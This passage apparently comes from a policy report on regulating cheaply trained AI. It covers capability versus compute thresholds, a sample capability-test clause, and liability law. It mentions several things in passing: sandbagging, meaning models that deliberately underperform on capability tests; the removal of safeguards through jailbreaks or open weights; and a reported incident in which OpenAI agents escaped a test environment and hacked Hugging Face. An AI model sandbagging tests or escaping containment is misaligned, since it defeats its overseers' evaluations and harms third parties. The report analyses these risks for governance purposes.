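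The evidence from Ireland is more favourable. Two studies by the psychiatrist Bobby Smyth and his colleagues found fewer people with disorders caused by the new drugs, and fewer drug-related psychiatric admissions, after the 2010 law. Kühnl and colleagues cite both studies but also describe Irish sellers replacing newly banned ingredients with uncontrolled ones. Ireland had banned a list of about 200 substances three months before its effect-based Act began, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effects of the two measures. Both measures encouraged the closure of shops selling the drugs, which may have mattered more than how either one defined the banned substances.

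### New drugs since the bans

The British government also hoped to remove the reason for inventing new drugs, since the Act would cover any variant from the start. Britain's forensic early-warning system identified eight new substances in the year before the Act and eight in the following year, when most samples dated from after the ban. A separate Welsh testing service found that the variety on sale had narrowed, from 128 new substances in its samples in the year before the ban to 73 in the year after.

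Across Europe, the number of designer drugs reported for the first time peaked at 101 in 2014 and fell to 51 in 2017. The EU agency thought national bans and enforcement in China, where many of the drugs come from, might both have contributed to the fall. The number was also close to 50 in several later years, including 53 in 2019 and 50 in 2025. One country's law had little effect on this because producers sell to many countries at once, and most of those still rely on lists or chemical families. Even in Britain, a chemist had some reason to avoid the older list, because its penalties were higher.

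The newest drugs are also more dangerous. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) describes producers switching ingredients and selling newer drugs to avoid controls. Lorraine Nolan, the agency's director, told Euronews (2026) that one gram of a new synthetic opioid can make several thousand lethal doses. At least 7,600 people died of overdoses in the EU in 2024, most often from opioids combined with other drugs, though the total does not separate out deaths involving the new drugs.

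Nitazenes are a particular worry because dealers press them into fake painkillers and tranquillisers, so buyers may not know they are taking an opioid. Seizures of such tablets have risen sharply from 380 in 2022, according to Agence Europe's *EU drugs agency worried about spread of new synthetic molecules*. Britain's effect-based law covered the sale of every nitazene from the day it arrived, yet the National Crime Agency linked 333 deaths to nitazenes in 2024. The government has since added all nitazenes to the older list, and China banned them in July 2025.

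Effect-based law deprived British sellers of the argument that their product was too new to be illegal, and anyone drafting a similar rule for AI models would want it to do the same. Respectable shops stopped selling the drugs and many casual users stopped taking them, but producers abroad kept inventing new ones, and street dealers kept selling them to people in prisons and hostels.

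## Legal triggers based on what an AI system can do

An AI law modeled on Britain's drug ban would use a capability-based trigger, which imposes duties on a model because of what it can be shown to do, however little compute its training used. The EU already defines its most important AI categories by ability, but in practice it relies on compute because ability is hard to measure.

### What sets off the duties in current laws

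The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules cover models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A small developer could hardly tell from this definition whether the rules applied, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a training compute threshold. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

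The Commission considered a precise list of abilities unworkable and called compute an "imperfect proxy". What a model can do still decides unusual cases. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the class even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A model trained with less compute than the threshold still belongs to the class if it can do a wide range of things.

Stricter duties, including risk assessment and incident reports, apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can submit benchmark scores to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't argue that its safeguards make a powerful model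 harmless. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on factors such as its size, test results and number of users.

American states use simpler measures. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue as a trigger.

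The EU's Digital Services Act has a trigger that does not depend on how an AI system was trained. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act because it searches the web and has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*). Both facts were easy to establish, since anyone can see that ChatGPT searches the web and OpenAI itself had reported about 159 million users of the search function.

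If Byrnes's brain-based figures are right, the five developers in the rented office would need about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is below every compute threshold in these laws.

| Rule | Trigger | Would it cover the five developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Wide range of abilities, normally shown by more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Only as an exception |
| EU, systemic risk | Abilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation | Only if their model is as able as the best, or the Commission designates it |
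| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer's revenue | Not while they earn little |
| EU, Digital Services Act | What the service does, and 45 million monthly users | Not unless it becomes hugely popular |

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier comes closest to a capability-based trigger, but the European Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" as whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A cheaply trained model that equalled the best of 2026 might therefore fall below the standard two years later, while remaining just as useful to a fraudster. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, including those supplied free of charge, so it might not cover a small group that publishes weights as a hobby.

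### The dispute over compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for measuring compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, cloud providers can check it afterwards, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They accept that tests of ability track risk more closely, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They would use compute only to choose which models to test, then use the results to help decide what safeguards a developer needs.

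Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* is mainly concerned with cost. It warns that without a first filter, such as a compute threshold, every start-up would have to pay to test every model it made for dangerous abilities, and most of those tests would find nothing. The article also dismisses the idea of secret training, arguing that no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is a reasonable assumption about a company with that much to lose, but it doesn't apply to five people training a model on twenty gaming computers.

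Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued against compute thresholds in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute is expensive, so developers try to use less of it even when no law gives them a reason to. If legislators keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, they miss smaller firms that reach the same ability a little later for less money. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. The governor of California had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the next generation of models, and Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that OpenAI's first o1 models would probably have fallen outside it.

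Changes in training have since strengthened Ball's case. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually used about 1% as much compute. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it thinks OpenAI built by training GPT-4o further in step-by-step reasoning. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%, though some of that gain came from giving the model longer to reason about each answer. Compute used for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months. Tools such as a web browser add ability after training, so a count of training FLOP doesn't include their effect.

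By 2026, the EU's compute threshold was also becoming too broad. Bertuzzi reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), that tens of models would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had put a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list.

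The two sides partly agree. Transformer, like Heim and Koessler, wants tests of a model's abilities to determine what its developer must do, and Ball would accept reporting duties for the largest training runs. The two sides disagree about using training compute as the first filter. If a dangerous model needs no more compute than a harmless one, that filter fails, and legislators have only the ability tests, which both sides consider slow and expensive.

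### A sample clause

Some versions of SB 1047 also covered any model with abilities similar to those of models above its compute line, which Transformer's article calls "a bit of a fudge". A clause that avoids the fudge has to name an ability and say how to measure it. Here is one for breaking into computers, with illustrative figures:

1. A covered model is an AI model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that, in an official test, completes at least half of the reference tasks without human help.
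2. The reference tasks are 100 exercises in computer intrusion, each of which takes a qualified professional about a day. The authority writes them and keeps them secret.
3. A laboratory licensed by the authority runs the test. It may first spend up to 200 hours of expert work and €50,000 of computing on adapting the model and connecting it to tools that anyone can obtain.
4. Nobody may supply a covered model to the public without the authority's permission. The test may take place before or after the supply begins.

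The clause names one task because "dangerous" is no easier to measure than "general". It keeps the test questions secret and uses a licensed laboratory because of two objections raised in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025). Developers can train a model on the questions of a public test, and since no standard method exists, two evaluators can disagree about whether the law covers the same model. American courts had the same trouble deciding which drugs were "substantially similar" to controlled ones. A licensed laboratory with a fixed set of tasks would reduce such disagreement, as standard laboratory tests did in Britain.

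The pass mark needs some margin for luck. If the tasks are independent, a model that would complete 45% of them in the long run has about an 18% chance of completing at least 50 out of 100. A prosecutor could choose to bring charges only when a model completes at least 60. A model with a long-run rate of exactly 50% would do that less than 3% of the time.

Clause 3 sets how hard the tester tries to elicit the ability, which probably matters more than the pass mark. A model might complete 10 tasks as downloaded and 60 after a skilled team has worked on it for a month.

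### Where the clause breaks down

A model that passes a capability test can do the tasks in it, but a model that fails may still be able to do them. Suppose a tester has a model attempt one difficult intrusion 100 times, and it never succeeds. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail all 100 attempts in about one test in twenty, and an attacker who let it try 1,000 times could expect 30 successes.

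An AI law will work better if the state has to prove that a model has a given ability than if the developer has to prove that it lacks it. In drug regulation, British prosecutors have often proved that a substance has an effect, but no seller in New Zealand ever managed to prove that a product was low-risk.

Adapting a model can greatly change its test results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a set of competition mathematics problems when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, according to Epoch AI. That training used only about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. A laboratory that tested the base model without adapting it would have badly underestimated what further training could make it do.

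The allowance in clause 3 deals with part of this, but any figure is arbitrary. A criminal group may have more than €50,000. If the allowance were large enough, the clause would cover almost any good open model, including ones that few people could ever turn into hacking tools. A drug tester doesn't have to make this guess, because hardly any customers could turn a legal powder into a banned one at home.

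Current EU rules do little to address adaptation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, somebody who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses less. The reasoning training in both of Epoch AI's examples would probably have fallen below that threshold too.

A model may also do worse in a test than it could. Heim and Koessler mention that developers might design a model to fail known benchmarks while keeping the ability, and that deceptive models might underperform without being designed to, which researchers call sandbagging. Keeping the test tasks secret makes it harder for developers to design a model to fail them. If the laboratory has the weights, it can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which may bring back an ability that somebody trained it to hide.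 Chemists testing a synthetic cannabinoid don't have this difficulty, because its effect on the receptors in a cell culture doesn't depend on what its maker wants.

A given dose of a drug will affect the brain about the same way in 2036 as it did in 2016, so the British definition can stay as it is. A fixed capability threshold for AI becomes outdated in two ways. Ordinary products improve until most of them pass it, and defenders repair their systems until passing it indicates less danger. Heim and Koessler make the second point about compute thresholds, noting that the same ability may pose less risk once a society has adapted to it. A moving threshold, like the EU's, stops covering older models that are still dangerous. The authority would have to rewrite its 100 tasks regularly, which may be difficult given how slowly the Commission has dealt with a single number.

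Someone must also pay for the testing. At €100 an hour, the adaptation that clause 3 allows would cost up to €70,000, probably about the price of twenty good gaming computers. The five developers would have to spend as much on the test as on the hardware, and a university group would have to pay for a test of every model it released. If the state paid, testing 1,000 models a year would cost up to €70 million. An AI authority could test selectively, as the British police do with new drugs, choosing only models that had caused a complaint or become popular. However, this could miss a model that someone downloads once and uses to design a pathogen.

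The hardest problem is that the rule would also cover ordinary software. Clause 1 requires a wide range of abilities, which excludes network scanners such as Nmap, much as the Commission's guidelines exclude models that only play chess or forecast the weather. But a good general model that helps an office repair its own computers would pass the test, and if training were cheap, there would be many such models. The British government could exempt coffee because it is a different substance from synthetic cannabinoids, but an exemption for office assistants would also exempt the same weights when criminals use them. The authority could require permission for nearly every assistant on the market, or it could raise the threshold to cover only exceptional models and accept that the rest would help some criminals.

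### After somebody finds the model

The clause is more useful once the authority has a particular model to test. Suppose a hosting site offers the five developers' weights and a security company complains. The laboratory downloads the weights, runs the test and reports that the model completed 64 tasks. The authority can then order the site to remove the file, and other sites can recognise exact copies by computing a digital fingerprint of each upload. This check fails if somebody fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format, because any change to the file produces a new fingerprint. The authority would then have to show that the new file came from the old one, or test the new file.

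A criminal charge would also require proof of what the developers knew. If the offence covered only people who knew that their model could pass, developers would be safest if they never tested it. Legislators could extend the offence to recklessness, as Britain did for drug sellers, but a court would still have to decide how much testing to expect from five people with no money. The full range of a model's abilities may also become clear only after release, as the EU's legislators acknowledged in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*.

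None of this helps the authority find a model that nobody has declared. The EU has strong powers over AI providers, but it can use them only on providers it can identify. On 29 August 2026, its AI Office sent its first formal demands for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security and outside testing, and also sent demands to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

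From the outside, training a capable model in a rented office looks the same as training a poor one or rendering a film. Customs officers, by contrast, can open a parcel of powder and send a sample to a laboratory. If the five publish their model, the authority will probably learn of it from test scores that enthusiasts post within days, after thousands of people have downloaded it. If they keep the model to themselves and use it to write fraudulent emails, clause 4 does not apply, because they have supplied nothing to the public.

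## Liability for harm caused by AI

A lawsuit starts with an injury, so liability law can apply to a model that no authority knew about until it hurt somebody. Developers who expect to pay for injuries have a reason to test their models, add safeguards or keep a risky model off the market, even if nobody monitors the training. If a victim sues, the judge can order the developer to hand over test results, training records and internal emails. How careful liability makes developers depends on what victims have to prove and how often they succeed.

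### Negligence

Most claims over accidental harm rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose the hospital that lost money to fraudulent emails sues the five developers who trained the model in their rented office. It has to prove four things:

- Duty: the developers owed the hospital reasonable care. Courts readily accept such a duty towards people at foreseeable risk of physical injury. They are more reluctant when the loss is purely financial or a stranger's crime caused it.
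- Breach: the developers did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done, perhaps by never testing whether the model would help with fraud.
- Causation: the hospital would have kept its money if they had been careful, and the connection between their carelessness and the loss is close enough for a court to hold them responsible.
- Damage: the hospital suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates.

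The hospital's claim would probably fail on causation. The fraudster could have used another model or written the emails himself. The developers could also argue that his crime broke the chain between their carelessness and the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses this defence where a user has jailbroken a model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards), and argues that only a sophisticated jailbreak should excuse the developer. Otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and escape liability when somebody got past them. The distinction is hard to apply to open weights, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and thousands of unskilled people can download the result.

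### The Hand formula

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss if it happens. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces that probability.

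Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on tests and safeguards that would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. This would reduce expected damages by $9 million, so a court that weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents would find a developer who skipped it negligent. The court would not blame the developer for declining to spend another $2 million to cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, because that would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm.

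Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful they were. The table compares the two rules, assuming every victim sues and wins whenever the rule allows it.

| | Without the $5 million precaution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $1 million |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence | $10 million | $5 million |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $10 million | $6 million |

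Negligence and strict liability both make the precaution worth taking. But under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $1 million in harm, because a careful developer owes them nothing. This affects whether a developer releases the model. If the model would earn $5.5 million before the costs of precaution and liability, releasing it is profitable under negligence but loses money under strict liability.

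Both rules become weaker when victims don't win their claims. If successful claims covered only 40% of the harm, a developer who skipped the precaution would expect to pay $4 million in damages, less than the cost of the precaution.

The formula also requires the probability of harm, which nobody can measure well for AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* criticizes developers for confidently predicting benefits such as a cure for cancer when their lawyers will argue that the harms were impossible to predict. It adds that scholars disagree about whether negligence should depend on weighing costs at all. Juries rarely do the calculation, because judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

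### Dangerous activities and defective products

American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a person hit by rubble from a nearby dynamite blast, who can claim compensation even if the blaster took every reasonable precaution. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone involved is careful.

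Weil thinks courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability. That might work while only a few companies can build such systems. But if any five people with gaming computers could train one, the activity would no longer be uncommon, and courts might stop applying strict liability just as more people became able to cause harm. Legislators could avoid this problem by writing strict liability for AI into a statute.

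Product liability makes manufacturers and many sellers pay for harm from defective products. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, a bad design or a missing warning. In many American states, a victim who claims that a design was defective has to show that a safer one was feasible, which is close to proving negligence.

| Rule | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and damage |
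| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the damage |
| Product liability | The thing is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the damage |

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that product liability fits best when a person uses AI as a simple tool, and less well when harm results from a long exchange in which the person and the system shaped the plan together. In those cases, it says courts should reconstruct who steered what, but it accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when no record of the exchange survives. Developers who publish weights never see such a record, because the conversations take place on other people's computers.

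### Weil's proposal for near misses

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, identifies a weakness in American negligence law. A victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and deciding not to build the system does not count as one. Nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, so there may be no precaution to name. Weil would therefore apply strict liability.

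The other weakness of liability is that no company could pay for a large enough disaster, and there might be no working courts left to order payment. Developers would therefore ignore part of the risk even if they always paid for smaller accidents. Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to charge developers for the risk of a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it.

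Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

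Current law would not allow the punitive award Weil proposes. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them far exceed compensation. The judge in WhatsApp's case against the spyware company NSO limited punitive damages to nine times compensation. Weil's award is 200 times compensation, and the same limit would reduce it from $2 billion to $90 million. He thinks courts have the power to change these rules but that legislation is more likely to do so.

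Even a $2 billion award might be too small. If only one in ten equally risky deployments caused an accident that led to a lawsuit, developers would pay an average of $200 million for each deployment that created $2 billion of risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the average payment to match the risk, and few developers could pay that.

### Slow courts, late lawsuits and uncertain juries

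Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. They thought courts would adapt too slowly and reckless developers would ignore the threat of liability. Weil answers that legislators can announce the rules before anyone is hurt, and that this would work because developers respond to the damages they expect. For developers who underestimate the danger, he suggests compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious party, the insurer, a say in their decisions.

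They also worried that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. The argument is persuasive when a developer collects most of the benefit, but weaker for a free model, whose developers would pay for all the harm and earn nothing from its benefits.

The harder objection is that liability applies only after somebody has been hurt. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if companies expect few small accidents before a large one. This could be true of engineered pandemics, where the first visible accident may be the pandemic itself. In the discussion under his summary, Weil also accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that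 preventing the small accident would also have made the large one less likely.

Juries would also have to set damages for a harm that never happened. Weil points out that regulators have to make similar estimates, earlier and with less information. But Righetti's estimates of the yearly risk of a bioterrorist epidemic differed by a factor of almost a hundred. If a jury in the drug-trial case could reasonably pick any probability from 0.02% to 2%, the award could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion.

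Juries may also adjust their findings to get the result they want. In some American states, victims who are mostly to blame receive nothing, while in others their share of the blame only reduces the award. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors in AI cases, cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in the stricter states were less likely to assign the victim more than half the blame. A jury that knew how much each tenth of a percentage point would change the award might adjust Weil's probability in the same way.

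Weil also admits that liability cannot cover indirect effects of publishing a model. If Meta published a model and terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified copy, he thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. The court could not hold it liable if a rival merely learned from the model and the resulting competition led another company to release something unsafe.

### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

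The directive also makes a victim's case easier to prove. If the case is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability for a weakness in its product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). This would cover a firm that sold a version of somebody else's model with the safeguards removed.

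The hospital still could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that they cannot claim for money lost through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

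EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and until they do, victims generally cannot rely on it against a private company. By October, Germany had taken significant steps and Spain was still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft five days before it, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

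The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Since 30 September 2026, Italy's own rules have let people harmed by an AI system ask for evidence, rely on a presumption of causation unless the defendant disproves it, and sue the defendant's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software as a product, but it does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

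### American statutes and bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had unsuccessfully tried a similar defence before a Canadian tribunal, claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. According to Mondaq, the statute does not create strict liability, so victims still have to prove causation and foreseeability. The law will matter most when an AI agent does damage that nobody asked for. It does little for a hospital attacked by a fraudster, because a human chose to carry out the attack.

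Several federal proposals would do more for victims:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about a product, or strict liability. It would treat AI systems as products, which Mondaq says would also prevent developers from claiming the immunity that websites have for other people's content.
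- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would excuse victims from proving that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in autumn 2026, concerns hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.
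- On 7 October, a House Democrat published a draft to make suing AI developers easier, as reported by Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Congress had passed none of these by early December. Senate leaders were also discussing a duty of care for AI companies that would override some state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) judged that plan unlikely to become law because President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules. The bill from Hawley and Murphy is the most relevant to cheaply trained AI because liability under it would depend on what an agent can do and what its developer had reason to know. But like a capability-based trigger, it could reduce a developer's legal risk if the developer doesn't test its agent.

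New Jersey's A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, is stricter. It would classify chatbots as products and hold providers liable for any injury to a user, however careful the provider had been, according to the National Law Review. Anyone who "distributes, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot would count as a provider, which could include a shop with a customer-service bot. The bill protects only users, so the hospital would again recover nothing. The bill had cleared one committee and was waiting in another when the article appeared.

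SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026, would instead protect developers of frontier models from liability for the largest disasters, such as a hundred deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It defines a frontier model as one with more than $100 million in computing costs, so a large company could escape liability for a disaster for which the five developers would be fully liable.

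### Whether a chatbot is a product

The best-known American ruling on liability for harm caused by AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after heavy use of a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the app to go ahead, but not claims over the ideas in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The decision came before any trial and does not bind other courts. The parties settled in January 2026, so nobody appealed it.

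Similar claims against OpenAI are pending together in San Francisco. In Florida, victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families have sued over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The Florida cases are the most similar to the hospital's, because a criminal came between the model and the victims.

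A New York lawsuit avoids that difficulty because the plaintiff alleges that the model itself produced the harmful material. She says that X.AI's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexual images, and she has sued only the company, not the users who requested them (Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026)).

State attorneys general can largely avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a product by suing under consumer-protection law. Eight of them did so on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

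California's lawsuit of 16 November comes closest to Weil's idea of acting on near misses. It concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance because it endangers the public. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The amounts would depend on the number of violations and the profits, not on the scale of the disaster that might have happened. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

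### Whether lawsuits have changed what developers do

Companies have added or announced safeguards after families sued them. When asked about the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI pointed to plans to send sensitive conversations to more careful models and to work with outside experts (Fortune, 2025). Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats before it settled the *Garcia* case (Fortune, 2026).

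The timing fits the theory, but the companies also faced bad publicity and political pressure, and either alone might have prompted the changes. The changes also do not show that the products became safer.

OpenAI's legal defenses are better evidence of an incentive to build safeguards. In the Raine case, the company disputes what caused the death and says ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. OpenAI won an earlier defamation suit, brought by a radio host over false statements ChatGPT made about him, partly because of its guardrails (ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*). A company that expects more lawsuits therefore has reason to build safeguards and keep records of them. It is harder to tell whether the company will build the safeguards that work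 best or those that look best in court.

Companies also respond to liability by trying to pay less. OpenAI's support for the Illinois proposal suggests that the company takes the threat of damages seriously. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Contract terms like these can remove the incentive to make AI safer. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would both bar enforcement of unreasonable limits that developers place on their liability.

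## Developers who cannot pay or cannot be found

A court can order a careless developer to pay $1 billion, but the victims can collect only what the developer owns. Today the strongest models come from companies with billions to lose, so the threat of damages gives them a reason to be careful. If training became cheap, people with hardly any money could build comparable models. Some victims would then win judgments that the developers could not pay, and developers who expected this would have less reason to prevent the harm.

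### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if their assets are too small to pay the damages they might owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people take too few precautions, engage in too many risky activities and have little reason to buy liability insurance. A court can take no more than everything they own, so a $1 billion accident costs them no more than one that just bankrupts them.

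The table uses the same developer as before, who can spend $5 million on tests and safeguards to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. It assumes strict liability and that victims always sue.

| Developer's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $4.5 million |
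| $50 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| $60,000 | $600 | $60 | $540 |

The $5 million precaution saves a developer money only if the developer has more than about $556 million. A developer with $50 million would save only $450,000 in expected payments by spending $5 million on care, so it takes none. The last row roughly describes the five developers in the rented office, if they own only their gaming computers. They would not gain from spending $541 on a precaution that prevents $9 million of expected harm.

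Negligence works slightly better than strict liability here because a careful developer owes nothing, which lowers the break-even point to $500 million. Raising the award does not help, because a developer with $50 million would lose only $50 million even if Weil's punitive damages added billions to the judgment.

Poor developers also release models that rich ones would hold back. Under strict liability, a rich developer would lose money on a model that earns $5.5 million. The developer with $50 million releases it without the precaution and expects to pay $500,000 in damages and make a $5 million profit, while the public bears $10 million of expected harm.

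The model leaves out conscience, reputation and the unpleasantness of being sued, which would lead many small developers to test their AI models even without fear of damages. Forming a company does not fully protect developers either, because under American law people usually remain liable for their own negligence. However, they can often clear the resulting debt through personal bankruptcy unless they caused the injury wilfully and maliciously.

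There is some evidence that liability pushes dangerous work towards small firms. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They compared more and less hazardous industries, so other differences between those industries may explain part of the increase. Cheap training would make this shift easier in AI, because a small firm would no longer need a large firm's data centre.

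### Defendants out of reach

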